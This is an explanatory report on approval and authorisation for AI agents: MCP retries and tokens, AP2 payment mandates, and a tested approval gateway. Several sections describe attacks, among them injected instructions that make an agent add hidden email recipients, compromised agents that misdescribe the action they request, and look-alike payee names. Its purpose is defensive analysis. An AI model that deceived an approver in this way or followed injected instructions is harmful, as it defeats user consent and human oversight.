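Approvals can also go wrong after the user has answered. If the server deletes something and the connection fails before the result reaches the client, the client must send the request again with a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The current version of the protocol, unlike earlier ones, cannot resume a broken stream. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) tells servers to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and recommends that they stop work as soon as practical, but the work may already be finished by then.

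Repeating an operation is harmless if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

f(f(s)) = f(s).

Deleting a folder by a permanent identifier meets this condition, because the second attempt finds nothing to delete. Deleting it by name is riskier, since the user may have created a new folder called Drafts between the two attempts. A tool that deletes "the 60 oldest drafts" fails the condition, because a second run deletes 60 newer drafts that the user didn't ask to delete.

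The repeated request has the same user, arguments and notes, so it passes the first four checks in the table if it arrives in time. The server uses the random number n to detect the repeat. When the first retry arrives, the server marks n as used in an indivisible step, so that two copies of the server cannot both accept the retry. The server then carries out the deletion and stores the result. If the retry arrives again, the server returns the stored result and deletes nothing.

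If the server crashes after marking n but before deleting anything, the files remain and the user has to approve again. If the server marked n after the deletion instead, a crash between the two steps would lead to a second deletion. Agenra also counts a permission as used before the tool runs.

Many web services handle repeated requests with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a server that has already completed a request with the same key should return the earlier result. MCP has no such field. MarlzRana (2026) proposed one for the Python SDK in March, during a discussion among developers in financial services. A contributor replied that the SDK couldn't add fields before the specification did and that the idea had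 been deferred to a later proposal. The July revision's list of changes doesn't include it.

For calls that involve a question, n can serve the same purpose. For other calls, the tool's designer can add an argument for a key, but a model that fills it in might well write a new key when it retries after an error. The server would then treat the retry as a new request.

A client could also start over by sending the original call without requestState. The server would then ask a new question with a new number. A person asked again to confirm deleting 60 drafts might notice that something is wrong, but a client that answers automatically would approve the second deletion too.

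### The NSA's guidance

The US National Security Agency described several of these gaps in May 2026, two months before the revision. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists "poor approval workflows" among its concerns and quotes the specification's statement that MCP cannot enforce its own principles. It notes that many applications ask users to approve both access to an account and individual actions, but that some provide no way to build in such approvals. A server the user has already approved can often gain new functions or access to more data without another approval.

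The guidance also notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency, which leaves the job to client developers, who may do it badly or overlook it. The server is a better place to enforce it, because after a broken connection only the server has a record of whether it acted.

The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures, expiry times and replay protection to sensitive messages, so that each request is tied to a time and a context. The July revision does part of this for requestState, but it doesn't require signatures on the original call or the user's answer.

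If the client signed the answer with its key, the server could check which client sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. The server still could not tell whether a person gave the answer, because a client that accepts every question automatically can sign those answers too.

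## Access tokens in the Model Context Protocol: whose authority the server uses

A tool call to a remote server often includes an access token, which the server can check for itself. MCP's rules for tokens follow OAuth 2.1, a draft of the standard behind web pages where users decide whether an application may use their calendar. A valid token proves that a user once allowed a client to use a service within a certain scope, but not that the user wants the action in the current request.

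### One consent, then hundreds of calls

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user has asked for a board presentation from the company's file store. The user owns the files, the assistant is the client, and the file store is the tool server. A separate authorisation server, such as the company's login service, issues the tokens. The assistant has never connected to this file store, so it needs permission first.

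1. The assistant calls the file store without a token. The store refuses with the status code 401 and points to a document naming the authorisation servers it trusts.
2. The assistant opens a page from one of those authorisation servers in the user's browser. The user signs in and agrees to a scope, such as reading files.
3. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token.
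4. The assistant attaches the token to this request and to every later one.

The user agrees only in step 2. As Dissanayaka points out, the assistant may rely on that agreement hundreds of calls later, for actions the user never pictured. Access tokens expire, but a client may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A new access token can therefore rest on consent the user gave months earlier. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user has left.

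### What the server checks

| Check | What it prevents | Reply if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: an authorisation server that the tool server trusts issued the token | Tokens from unknown sources | 401 |
| Audience: the token is for this tool server | Use of a token meant for another service | 401 |
| Expiry: the token is still current | Indefinite use of a stolen token | 401 |
| Scope: the token covers this operation | Operations the user never allowed | 403 |

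Dissanayaka considers audience confusion, in which a server accepts a token issued for a different server, the most common exploit in production. Anyone who holds an access token can use it, and a company's file store and payroll system may well trust the same login service. If the payroll server doesn't check the token's audience, it will accept a token that the user granted for the file store. A dishonest server could then use the tokens it receives elsewhere.

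To prevent this, the client names the target server when it requests a token, the authorisation server ties the token to that target, and every tool server rejects tokens meant for others. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client and the tool servers to do their parts, but notes that the binding works only if the authorisation server supports it.

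This does not apply to every MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and a server that runs as a local program on the user's machine should take its credentials from its environment instead.

### Demanding a wider scope

Suppose the assistant's token permits only reading, and the model proposes deleting the folder Drafts. The file store can refuse and name the scope it needs. Without some optional details, the reply looks like this:

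```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:delete"
```

The client should then request its earlier scopes plus files:delete from the authorisation server and retry the call with the new token. MCP calls this step-up authorisation. The MCP server may choose the scope based on the call's arguments, so it could require one scope for moving a file to the bin and another for permanently deleting a folder.

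The client can't get around this by reporting that the user agreed, because only the authorisation server can issue the wider token. But the user is agreeing to a kind of action rather than a specific deletion. The consent page may refer to "deleting files" without mentioning Drafts or its 400 files, and the new token will also let the client delete Contracts. A confirmation during the call can describe the one deletion. The client keeps its old scopes each time it adds one, so its permissions tend to grow as it works. The authorisation server also determines whether the user sees a consent page at all.

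Step-up also does little if the first token is already broad. When a server's initial refusal doesn't name a scope, clients request every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore calls for servers to publish only a basic set, and it lists catch-all scopes such as "full-access" as a common mistake. Railway's account-wide token, which its owner had created to manage domains, shows the damage such a scope can allow. Another listed mistake is treating a token's scope as sufficient permission. A file store that allows 50 deletions a day should enforce that limit even for a token with files:delete.

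### One identity at an outside service, many clients

The same guidance describes how a user's consent for one client can end up covering another. This can happen when a tool server connects many clients to an outside service. The guidance calls such a tool server a proxy server, though it needn't filter calls as a policy proxy does.

Suppose a proxy server called CalLink connects assistants to a calendar service. CalLink uses the same fixed client ID with the calendar service for every assistant's requests. Each assistant registers with CalLink through dynamic client registration, submitting details such as its name and a return address and automatically receiving its own client ID.

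Alice connects her usual assistant to CalLink. The calendar service asks whether CalLink may use her calendar, she agrees, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. Later, she follows a stranger's link, which makes her browser request access for a client she has never used. CalLink forwards the request under its usual identity. The calendar service finds the cookie and doesn't ask Alice for permission, so the new client gets access to her calendar through CalLink.

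The calendar service had correctly recorded Alice's consent for CalLink. But the decision concerned a new client, and nobody had asked Alice about that client. Like Hardy's compiler, CalLink mistakenly used authority it held for one party on behalf of another.

The guidance requires CalLink to keep its own record of the clients each user has approved, and to check it before contacting the calendar service. If R is the set of approved pairs, CalLink may forward a request from client k for user u only when

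(u, k) ∈ R.

If the pair is missing, CalLink shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the one the client registered. Any consent cookie must name the client, because a cookie that records only "this user has consented" would repeat the original mistake. CalLink also gives each request a single-use value, without which the request can't complete, and may store that value in the browser only after the user approves. If CalLink stored it when the page loaded, a request could go through without anyone approving it.

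Alice's consent is verified because she gives it on CalLink's own page, but she is consenting to a connection, so her consent covers every later call within the scope. The verification also depends on the page identifying the client correctly, and a client that registers dynamically sets its own name.

### Why a server may not forward the client's token

When CalLink needs calendar data, it should use a token that the calendar service's authorisation server issued to CalLink. MCP forbids "token passthrough", which here would mean forwarding the token that the assistant sent, even though this would be simpler and may seem harmless for a server that only relays requests.

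One reason is that it can let an assistant bypass limits. Suppose CalLink allows each assistant 100 calendar changes an hour. If the calendar service accepts the assistant's own token, the assistant can call the service directly and ignore the cap. According to the guidance, request validation and traffic monitoring can be bypassed in the same way. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one service can use the token to access the others.

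The records also become less reliable. CalLink may be unable to read a token that another service issued, so it can't tell which client is calling. The calendar service's log may list someone other than CalLink as the sender, even though CalLink sent the request. After 400 appointments disappear, the two companies may be unable to work out which program deleted them.

Separate tokens fix this, but CalLink now has to hold calendar tokens for many users and pick the right one for each call. The March 2025 Model Context Protocol rules already required servers to keep a secure mapping between the outside service's tokens and their own. If CalLink gets the mapping wrong, Bob's request runs with Alice's authority even though every token is genuine.

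### From March 2025 to July 2026

MCP had no authorisation framework until the revision of 26 March 2025, according to its changelog. Later revisions mostly made the rules about audience and client identity stricter.

| Revision | Main changes for tokens | How an unknown client registers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Servers must validate tokens, but no rule explicitly mentions audience | Dynamic registration recommended |
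| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it | Dynamic registration still recommended |
| 25 November 2025 | Servers can request wider scopes step by step | Metadata documents recommended, dynamic registration optional |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names it | Dynamic registration deprecated |

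In the March version, a tool server could also act as its own authorisation server. The June revision separated the roles by classifying tool servers as "resource servers", which receive tokens that an authorisation server issues. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this among its major changes. The July 2026 check protects clients that deal with many authorisation servers. Without it, a dishonest server might trick the client into sending it a code that an honest one had issued.

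Dynamic registration suited MCP at first because an assistant can't know in advance every server its user will want, but its drawbacks became clear with use. A Model Context Protocol blog post explains that anyone can write to the registration database, and that each installed copy of an application typically gets its own ID, so an administrator may find thousands of records for one program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that the resulting clients are anonymous, with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

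With a metadata document, the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses. This ties the client to a domain, but it can't prove which program on the user's computer is waiting for the reply. Dynamic registration still works for older authorisation servers, but Model Context Protocol (2026) schedules it for removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

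Its removal won't make the consent record unnecessary, because a calendar service that can identify only CalLink can't tell a new client from an old one, however the client registered.

Tabata notes that the July changes contain no fundamentally new authorisation concepts, since OAuth deployments have dealt with these problems for years. The harder part is getting thousands of independently built servers to apply the rules.

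### How many servers follow the rules

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server without authentication doesn't necessarily break the protocol's rules. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database and let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

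In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys counted 12,520 services reachable from the internet in April 2026, including 687 that appeared to offer control of the underlying system. About 90 had tools with names like "run_command". Censys read the lists of tools but never called one, so some of these servers may still require a token before running a tool.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. The result may not apply to all OAuth servers, because they tested only those with dynamic registration and left out 316 behind strict company access controls, which were probably better protected. They also counted it as a flaw if an anonymous client could register any return address, which was true of 114 servers. This is dangerous, but MCP requires only that the address use an encrypted connection or point to the user's own machine.

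Some of the other flaws also affect consent. On 72 servers, the consent process didn't show users the address that would receive the result. Twelve accepted client IDs that nobody had registered, so an unknown program could appear on the consent page under a familiar name, and even a careful reader could approve it. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected users to an outside service, typically under an identity registered in advance, so many probably met two of the conditions for the CalLink failure. None of the study's nine kinds of flaw covers whether a server asked for consent again for each new client.

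Token passthrough looks rarer. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used a scanner to search the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry for places where a server puts a caller's credential into an outgoing request. It flagged 98 servers, or 0.68%. Kraishan checked 42 of the findings by hand and confirmed 33, which lowers the estimate to 0.54%.

That figure is a lower bound. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had flagged nothing and found real problems in two, both token passthrough. The sample is small, but if it is even roughly typical, the scanner misses more cases than it finds. Including servers that never call another service also lowers the percentage.

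Neither study tested whether servers reject a token issued for a different audience, so there is no good estimate of how many follow the rule Dissanayaka considers most important.

### A valid token and a misread request

Suppose everyone follows every rule. An authorisation server that the file store trusts issued the assistant's token ten minutes ago, for use at that store, with files:delete in its scope. The user approved the assistant on a page that identified it correctly. The model then misreads "clear out old drafts" as meaning the whole folder. The token still passes the checks on issuer, expiry, audience and scope, so the store deletes 400 files unless it has some other limit.

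A narrower scope would protect other folders and services. A scope limited to this task would be much harder to write, because one that lets the assistant delete the 60 old drafts will normally also cover the recent drafts and misfiled contracts in the same folder.

Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can show that a grant is valid, but that it "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." Dissanayaka leaves that judgement to the "agent layer", which would check each request for wider permission against the user's intent. If that layer is part of the client, the server again depends on the program that may have misinterpreted the user.

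The Agentic AI Foundation reports another proposal from Dissanayaka, for agents that work in the background. Before a sensitive action, the user would get a phone notification and could authorise that particular task, using the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard. As with any approval by phone, this would catch the mistake only if the notification specified exactly what would be deleted. If it described the action only as deleting files, the user would have every reason to approve, having just asked the assistant to do that.

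## Payments: carrying the buyer's agreement to the party that moves the money

For online payments, European law requires an approval that specifies the exact transaction. This rule, called dynamic linking, is Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389. It predates AI shopping agents but addresses a risk they also pose, that the program preparing a payment may misstate it.

### Putting the amount and the payee into the code

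Strong customer authentication means that payers prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as holding a registered phone and giving a fingerprint. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that, for remote payments, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. Under Article 5, the payer must see both, and the resulting authentication code must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to, and any change to either invalidates the code.

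One way to do this is to compute the code as

t = MAC(k, (a, p, n)),

where a is the amount, p the payee, n a number used only once, and k a secret key that only the bank and the buyer's banking app hold. An MCP server can protect its notes with the same construction, but here the key is on the buyer's phone, so the code also shows that the phone took part.

Suppose a fraudulent shopping page advertises shoes for €80 but sends the bank a request to pay €800 to a stranger. The bank's app shows the request it received, so the buyer sees "€800" and an unfamiliar name, and can refuse. If the page requests the €80 payment, obtains a code and then changes the amount, the code no longer matches the payment. The bank doesn't need to trust the page in either case. The page can still show false information about anything the code doesn't cover, such as whether the shoes exist. A buyer who approves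 the €800 request without reading it also gives the page a valid code for that amount.

According to another EBA answer, when a company pays many suppliers at once, the code must be specific to the batch's total amount and payees. A batch may contain thousands of account numbers, but the company knows them all before it approves. Someone who tells an agent to buy shoes when the price falls doesn't yet know the amount and may not know the shop, so dynamic linking suits that approval poorly.

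The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation has not yet changed the rule. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of member states' governments adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026. Parliament had yet to vote at the start of November. The regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Radiocor's *Ue*, so the 2018 rule should remain in force until at least mid-2028. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* lists changes that include clearer rules for merchant-initiated payments and a ban on authentication methods that depend solely on a smartphone. Banks that rely on phone approvals will therefore need an alternative.

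### AP2 and its two mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version covered only purchases made with the buyer present, as AP2's original roadmap shows. Version 0.2 also covers purchases made when the buyer is absent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is continuing the standardisation work.

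AP2 extends dynamic linking to the goods and to conditions the buyer sets in advance. It does this with mandates, which are signed records of what the buyer authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

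AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and writes the contents of the mandates. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows those contents to the buyer and obtains a signature. No language model may run this surface. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. The shop supplies the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. The designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require all checks to run in deterministic code.

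With the buyer present, a purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. The trusted surface shows the buyer both mandates, asks for something like a fingerprint, and signs them.
3. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout.
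5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain h = H(C), a digest of the shop's signed checkout C. If anyone changes the shoe, the quantity or the price, h changes and the mandates no longer match. The digest also lets the credential provider tie a payment to one checkout without seeing what the buyer bought.

According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job in this mode, because the buyer approves the final purchase. The protocol is more useful when the buyer is away.

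| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The final checkout and payment | Conditions for a later purchase, in "open" mandates |
| Who signs the final, "closed" mandates | The trusted surface, for the buyer | The agent, with its own key |
| What the verifiers check | The signatures, and that the mandates match the checkout | The same, plus the buyer's signature on the conditions and whether the purchase meets them |

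The agent's signature shows that the agent using the open mandate is the one the buyer gave it to, because the mandate contains that agent's public key. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The signature does not show that the buyer wants this purchase.

If a shop or credential provider doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed. It can then return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase directly, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes.

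### Whose key signs for the buyer

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to establish that the buyer agreed. In one, an issuer independent of the agent gives the buyer a digital credential, and the buyer's wallet uses it to sign the mandates. The shop then relies on the issuer and the wallet, so the buyer's agreement can count as verified consent.

In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after a part of its application that doesn't use a language model has asked the buyer to approve. This is simpler because nobody has to issue credentials to buyers first, but the shop has to trust the company to report the buyer's agreement truthfully. The model can't forge an approval as long as the company keeps the signing key out of the model's reach, as AP2 requires.

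### Two pairs of shoes and a €200 budget

Suppose a buyer is going away and wants the agent to buy up to two pairs of running shoes in the sales. The open mandates name two shops, Alder and Birch, and list the acceptable products. They allow one pair per purchase, at most €120 for each and €200 in total. If X is the list of products and P the list of shops, then purchase number i, of product xᵢ from shop pᵢ for amount aᵢ, must satisfy

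xᵢ ∈ X, pᵢ ∈ P, aᵢ ≤ 120, i ≤ 2, and a₁ + … + aᵢ ≤ 200.

The agent attempts four purchases in this order, each of a listed product.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| €95 at Alder | Accepted, leaving €105 |
| €80 at Cedar | Refused, because the buyer didn't name Cedar |
| €130 at Birch | Refused, because it is over €120 |
| €115 at Birch | Refused, because the total would be €210 |

Cedar should refuse the second purchase when it checks the checkout mandate. If Cedar is dishonest and skips the check, the credential provider still finds that Cedar isn't a permitted payee and releases no token. Neither check depends on what the agent reports about the buyer's wishes.

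The last refusal is different because Birch's price is acceptable on its own. Only a verifier with a record of the €95 spent at Alder can refuse the payment, and Birch has no reason to know that amount. The credential provider is the natural place to keep this record if both payments go through it. As with single-use approvals, it has to check and update the record in one indivisible step.

AP2 requires whoever evaluates a budget to keep this total. The limit on the number of purchases needs a similar record. With neither record, the mandate limits each purchase to €120 but doesn't limit total spending before it expires. AP2's sample mandates last an hour, and its specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

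The rules are weaker for a mandate meant for a single purchase. The agent must not reuse it unless the first attempt was rejected, but credential providers, card networks and processors only "may" reject overlapping uses. The server-side check is therefore optional, even though the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key behind deterministic code that checks each mandate before signing, which protects against the model but not against faults in the client's code.

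The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit for one purchase as a whole number of cents, then gives 100.50 as an example. It defines a budget as any number, without specifying a unit, and gives 1000.00 as an example. If one program writes €200 as 20000 cents and another reads the number as euros, the budget becomes €20,000 and the signature is still valid.

### Tests of AP2's reference code

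In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported testing version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code with the same 12 kinds of attack on approvals that they tried on MCP. Seven didn't apply. They ran three binding attacks, which try to make an approval cover a different payment, and the code rejected all three.

The first attack tried to hide a large payment behind two amounts that cancel out, such as 10,000 and −10,000. It failed because a payment has only one amount field, which must be a whole number. The second tried to redirect the money with a misleading shop name, but failed because the code compares the shop's identifier and ignores its name. The third tried to use an existing mandate for another payee or currency, which the code also rejected.

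The other two attacks partly succeeded. When the test program didn't save earlier spending and pass it back to the checking code, two payments that were each under the budget both went through, as with the €95 and €115 shoes. The code can check total spending against a budget, but the company that integrates it has to supply the record of earlier payments.

The remaining problem is in the sample approval screen, whose source code Kodathala and colleagues read. The screen shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. Two merchants can therefore look the same on the screen. The sample also doesn't limit the name's length or reveal invisible characters. A buyer could approve "Alder Shoes" but sign a payment to another business, and every later check would then protect that payment.

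Kodathala and colleagues classify both as problems with the sample or the integration, and they found no way to break a signed mandate. Their classification seems fair, since AP2's specification already calls for a trusted surface and a running total. But developers often start from sample code, and code that fails to total spending against a budget produces no error.

One of AP2's examples shows how the confirmation screen could differ from what the buyer signs, even without a misleading name. The agent's request to the wallet contains the screen's text in one object and the mandates in another. Both list a price of $150, but a compromised agent could make them differ, so the wallet has to compare the two or generate the screen from the mandates.

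### Payment tokens with built-in limits

Other schemes put the limits in the payment credential. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts AP2 with OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which pays through Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens. Stripe limits each token to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Cedar can't use a token issued for €95 at Alder, and Alder can't use it to charge €130 for shoes. Stripe can enforce these limits without interpreting anything the agent writes.

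The token contains much less information about the buyer's agreement. The agent's application requests it after the buyer confirms the purchase in that application, so Stripe has only the application's report that the buyer consented, within a small limit. The token doesn't list the shoes the buyer chose. It may well be enough for one inexpensive purchase, and the buyer doesn't need a separate wallet. Over many purchases, the application could request a new token each time, so somebody still has to track the total spent.

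A bank mandate can have similar limits. In TrueLayer's *The three levels of agentic autonomy*, an agent finds a wedding band and asks the buyer to approve a £200 deposit. The buyer has already authorised payments up to a set amount on that site, so they can tap "yes" without visiting the bank's page. Because the tap takes place in the agent's own channel, it is the earlier mandate that limits the possible loss.

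### A valid signature for the wrong shoes

None of these checks can detect a purchase that meets the conditions but isn't what the buyer meant. In AP2's sample of a successful purchase, the open mandate lists the product as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" and includes the size, women's 9, only at the end of the product code. The shop's later checkout includes the size in the product's title, but by then the buyer has left. The rule for matching products compares only the codes, so if the agent picked the wrong size, the buyer could sign without noticing and the purchase would pass.

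To stop an agent from "hallucinating" a purchase, AP2 requires signed proof of the buyer's intent, called a mandate. This blocks purchases outside the mandate, but the agent writes the mandate, so it can contain a misunderstanding before anyone signs it. AP2 therefore requires the agent to tell the buyer what it thinks it should buy. A shop can also ask the buyer to come back and clarify if the request doesn't identify a specific product, although a shop that wants the sale has some reason not to.

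Banks might detect some mistakes if they had the buyer's original words. Freshfields (2026) suggests that payment firms could use the original instruction, together with the agent's identity and history, to detect fraud. But AP2's designers, like MCP's, want to keep conversations private. Even if the bank received the instruction, it would still depend on the client's copy.

When a buyer disputes a purchase, the card network can combine the mandates and receipts and check that their digests match. If the payment was outside the limits, the record can show which company accepted it anyway. If it was within the limits, the record mostly helps the shop and the bank, because it shows that they did what the buyer signed for. AP2 supplies evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes. PayPal says accountability should rest with the user, the merchant or the issuer, not with the agent. That list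 leaves out the company that built the agent, even though its product is most likely at fault when the agent misreads the buyer.

The law doesn't yet settle whether a payment made by an AI tool counts as "authorised". TLT's *When AI shops for you* raises this question under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome. According to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, the UK's Mills Review found that the payment rules assume a human approves each transaction, but it considers the existing framework sound and doesn't propose rewriting it.

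Without guidance, Freshfields looks to the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. UK payment firms must reimburse many of these victims, even though the victims approved the payments. The analogy works best when an injected instruction sends an agent to a fraudulent shop. It is much weaker when shoes arrive in the wrong size, because an honest shop delivered what the mandate listed and there is no criminal. The planned EU regulation includes a refund right for consumers deceived by someone impersonating their bank, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, but that doesn't fit the case of the shoes either.

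A buyer who receives the wrong shoes can often return them. AP2's sample checkout includes 30-day returns, which would resolve most mistakes for the price of postage. Mistakes are harder to fix in another AP2 example, where a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. None of AP2's standard conditions can express "close", so the agent has to turn it into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent misreads the seating plan, the buyer may find out only on arrival, when it is too late to return the tickets.

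## An approval gateway under test: showing and signing the exact action

A payment approval can cover the amount and the payee because every payment has both. Emails, deletions and shell commands have no such standard fields, so a signed approval for them has to cover the whole call. Kodathala and colleagues, who tested MCP's confirmation questions and AP2, also built Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that uses such approvals. A "step-up" is an extra check required only for risky actions. ASU sits between the agent and its tools, as a policy proxy does, but it runs on a separate machine and sends risky calls to the user's phone for approval.

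Others had already specified approvals tied to a digest of the action. Kodathala and colleagues built ASU mainly to find out how much each part of such a design contributes.

### From a tool call to a signature

Suppose a user asks an agent to email report.txt to their boss, and an injected instruction leads the agent to add a blind copy to an outside address. With ASU, the call goes through these steps.

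1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants. It has no password for the mail server, so it can't send the email itself.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, the descriptor Δ, and computes its digest h.
3. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
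4. The user opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. The page shows a card drawn from Δ, and the user approves with a passkey, whose private key the agent can't reach.
5. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent sends its arguments again and they differ from the stored ones, nothing runs.

The digest is

h = H(JCS(Δ)).

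H is SHA-256, a standard digest function. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes how a program writes structured data as text. Without it, two programs could list the same fields in different orders and get different digests.

The descriptor contains the tool, the kind of effect (such as "send" or "delete"), the arguments with their types, and every recipient, account or file the call affects. It also records the user, the session, the agent, the claimed source of the request and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway converts file paths to their full form before computing the digest, and allows at most one amount per call. If a tool has a fixed list of arguments, the gateway refuses any call with an argument not on it. A tool without such a list always needs approval.

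The phone signs a challenge that contains the digest:

c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})).

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| tag | A fixed text naming ASU and the version of its format | Use of a signature made for another purpose |
| digest | h | Use of the approval for a different call |
| approval_id | The identifier of this pending request | Use of the approval for a later request to do the same thing |
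| nonce | A number used once | Reuse of an old signature |
| grant_digest | The digest of a standing permission, if the user ticked "allow similar"; otherwise empty | Adding or widening a permission after the user approves |

Because JCS labels each field, two different sets of values can't produce the same text. If the gateway joined the values without labels, the end of one could be mistaken for the beginning of the next.

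Anyone with the user's public key can later check that the phone signed this digest. The authentication code that protects an MCP server's notes can't serve as such evidence, because the server that checks the code can also create one. ASU's own processing takes a few milliseconds per call, far less than the time the user needs to read the card.

### What the user sees

A phone's passkey software does not display the challenge it signs, so the user depends on the card to see what they are approving. For the email, the card's title names both recipients, and a separate line warns that there are two. Argument names, which an agent can sometimes choose, appear in their own section so that nobody mistakes them for the gateway's labels. The card makes hidden characters visible and marks shortened text. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box at the bottom, labelled untrusted.

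Users can also tick "allow similar" to avoid approving the same kind of call again. The gateway, not the agent, writes this permission from the call shown on the card. The permission fixes the recipients, accounts and files, lets an amount vary up to a cap, and expires after a set time or number of uses.

### Nine designs and no human subjects

Kodathala and colleagues ran nine approval designs on the same gateway. In one, the user answers "yes" in the agent's chat. In another, the phone shows a card that the agent wrote. A third asks the user to approve the session instead of a particular call. Since the gateway is otherwise the same, comparing these designs with ASU shows the effect of each missing part.

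The scripted suite had 28 variants of attacks by a fully compromised agent and included 27,108 trials. A second set of tests used 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an injected task. In both, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the forbidden action appeared in the mock service's records.

The test used simple programs instead of people to decide whether to approve each action. One compared the whole card with the call that the user's task implied, which is better than any person would do. Another checked the main fields but missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a change to the part of an email address before the @ sign. A third treated the agent's text as true whenever the screen showed it. The results are therefore better evidence of the differences between designs than of how often real users would stop an attack.

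| Part of the design | Simulated approver | Attacks that succeed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to the digest | Skims the card | 100% | 0% |
| Card drawn by the gateway | Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Card drawn by the gateway | Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| The same card without the agent's explanation | Believes the agent's text | 54% | 5% |
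| Limits on repeated requests | Skims the card | 100% | 45–60% |

The first row covers arguments changed after approval, approvals used twice and standing permissions used for a new recipient. Its results, like the zeros for Uppala's proxy, mainly confirm that the software applies its rule.

A digest can't help if the user approves the wrong call. In the AgentDojo tests with false descriptions, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the injected one. With the gateway's card, 3% of the attacks still succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without the user's approval, such as fetching a web page.

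The card also has to show the whole call. A version that showed only the payee and the amount, as older payment approvals do, let through 20% of attacks with truthful descriptions, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter version did not show an email's extra recipient, for example.

The third row shows that the card can fail even when everything on it is correct. The simulated approver reads "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test" in the agent's box and ignores the second recipient in the title. Its approval produces a valid signature for the email with the blind copy. Removing the box takes away the text this approver relies on, but also the agent's reason for the action, which could be useful if the agent is honest. Nobody has measured how many people read the card this way. Until somebody does, leaving the explanation out of approvals for dangerous actions seems safer.

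### What the phone adds

The phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own machine, without a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks and in every comparison on AgentDojo.

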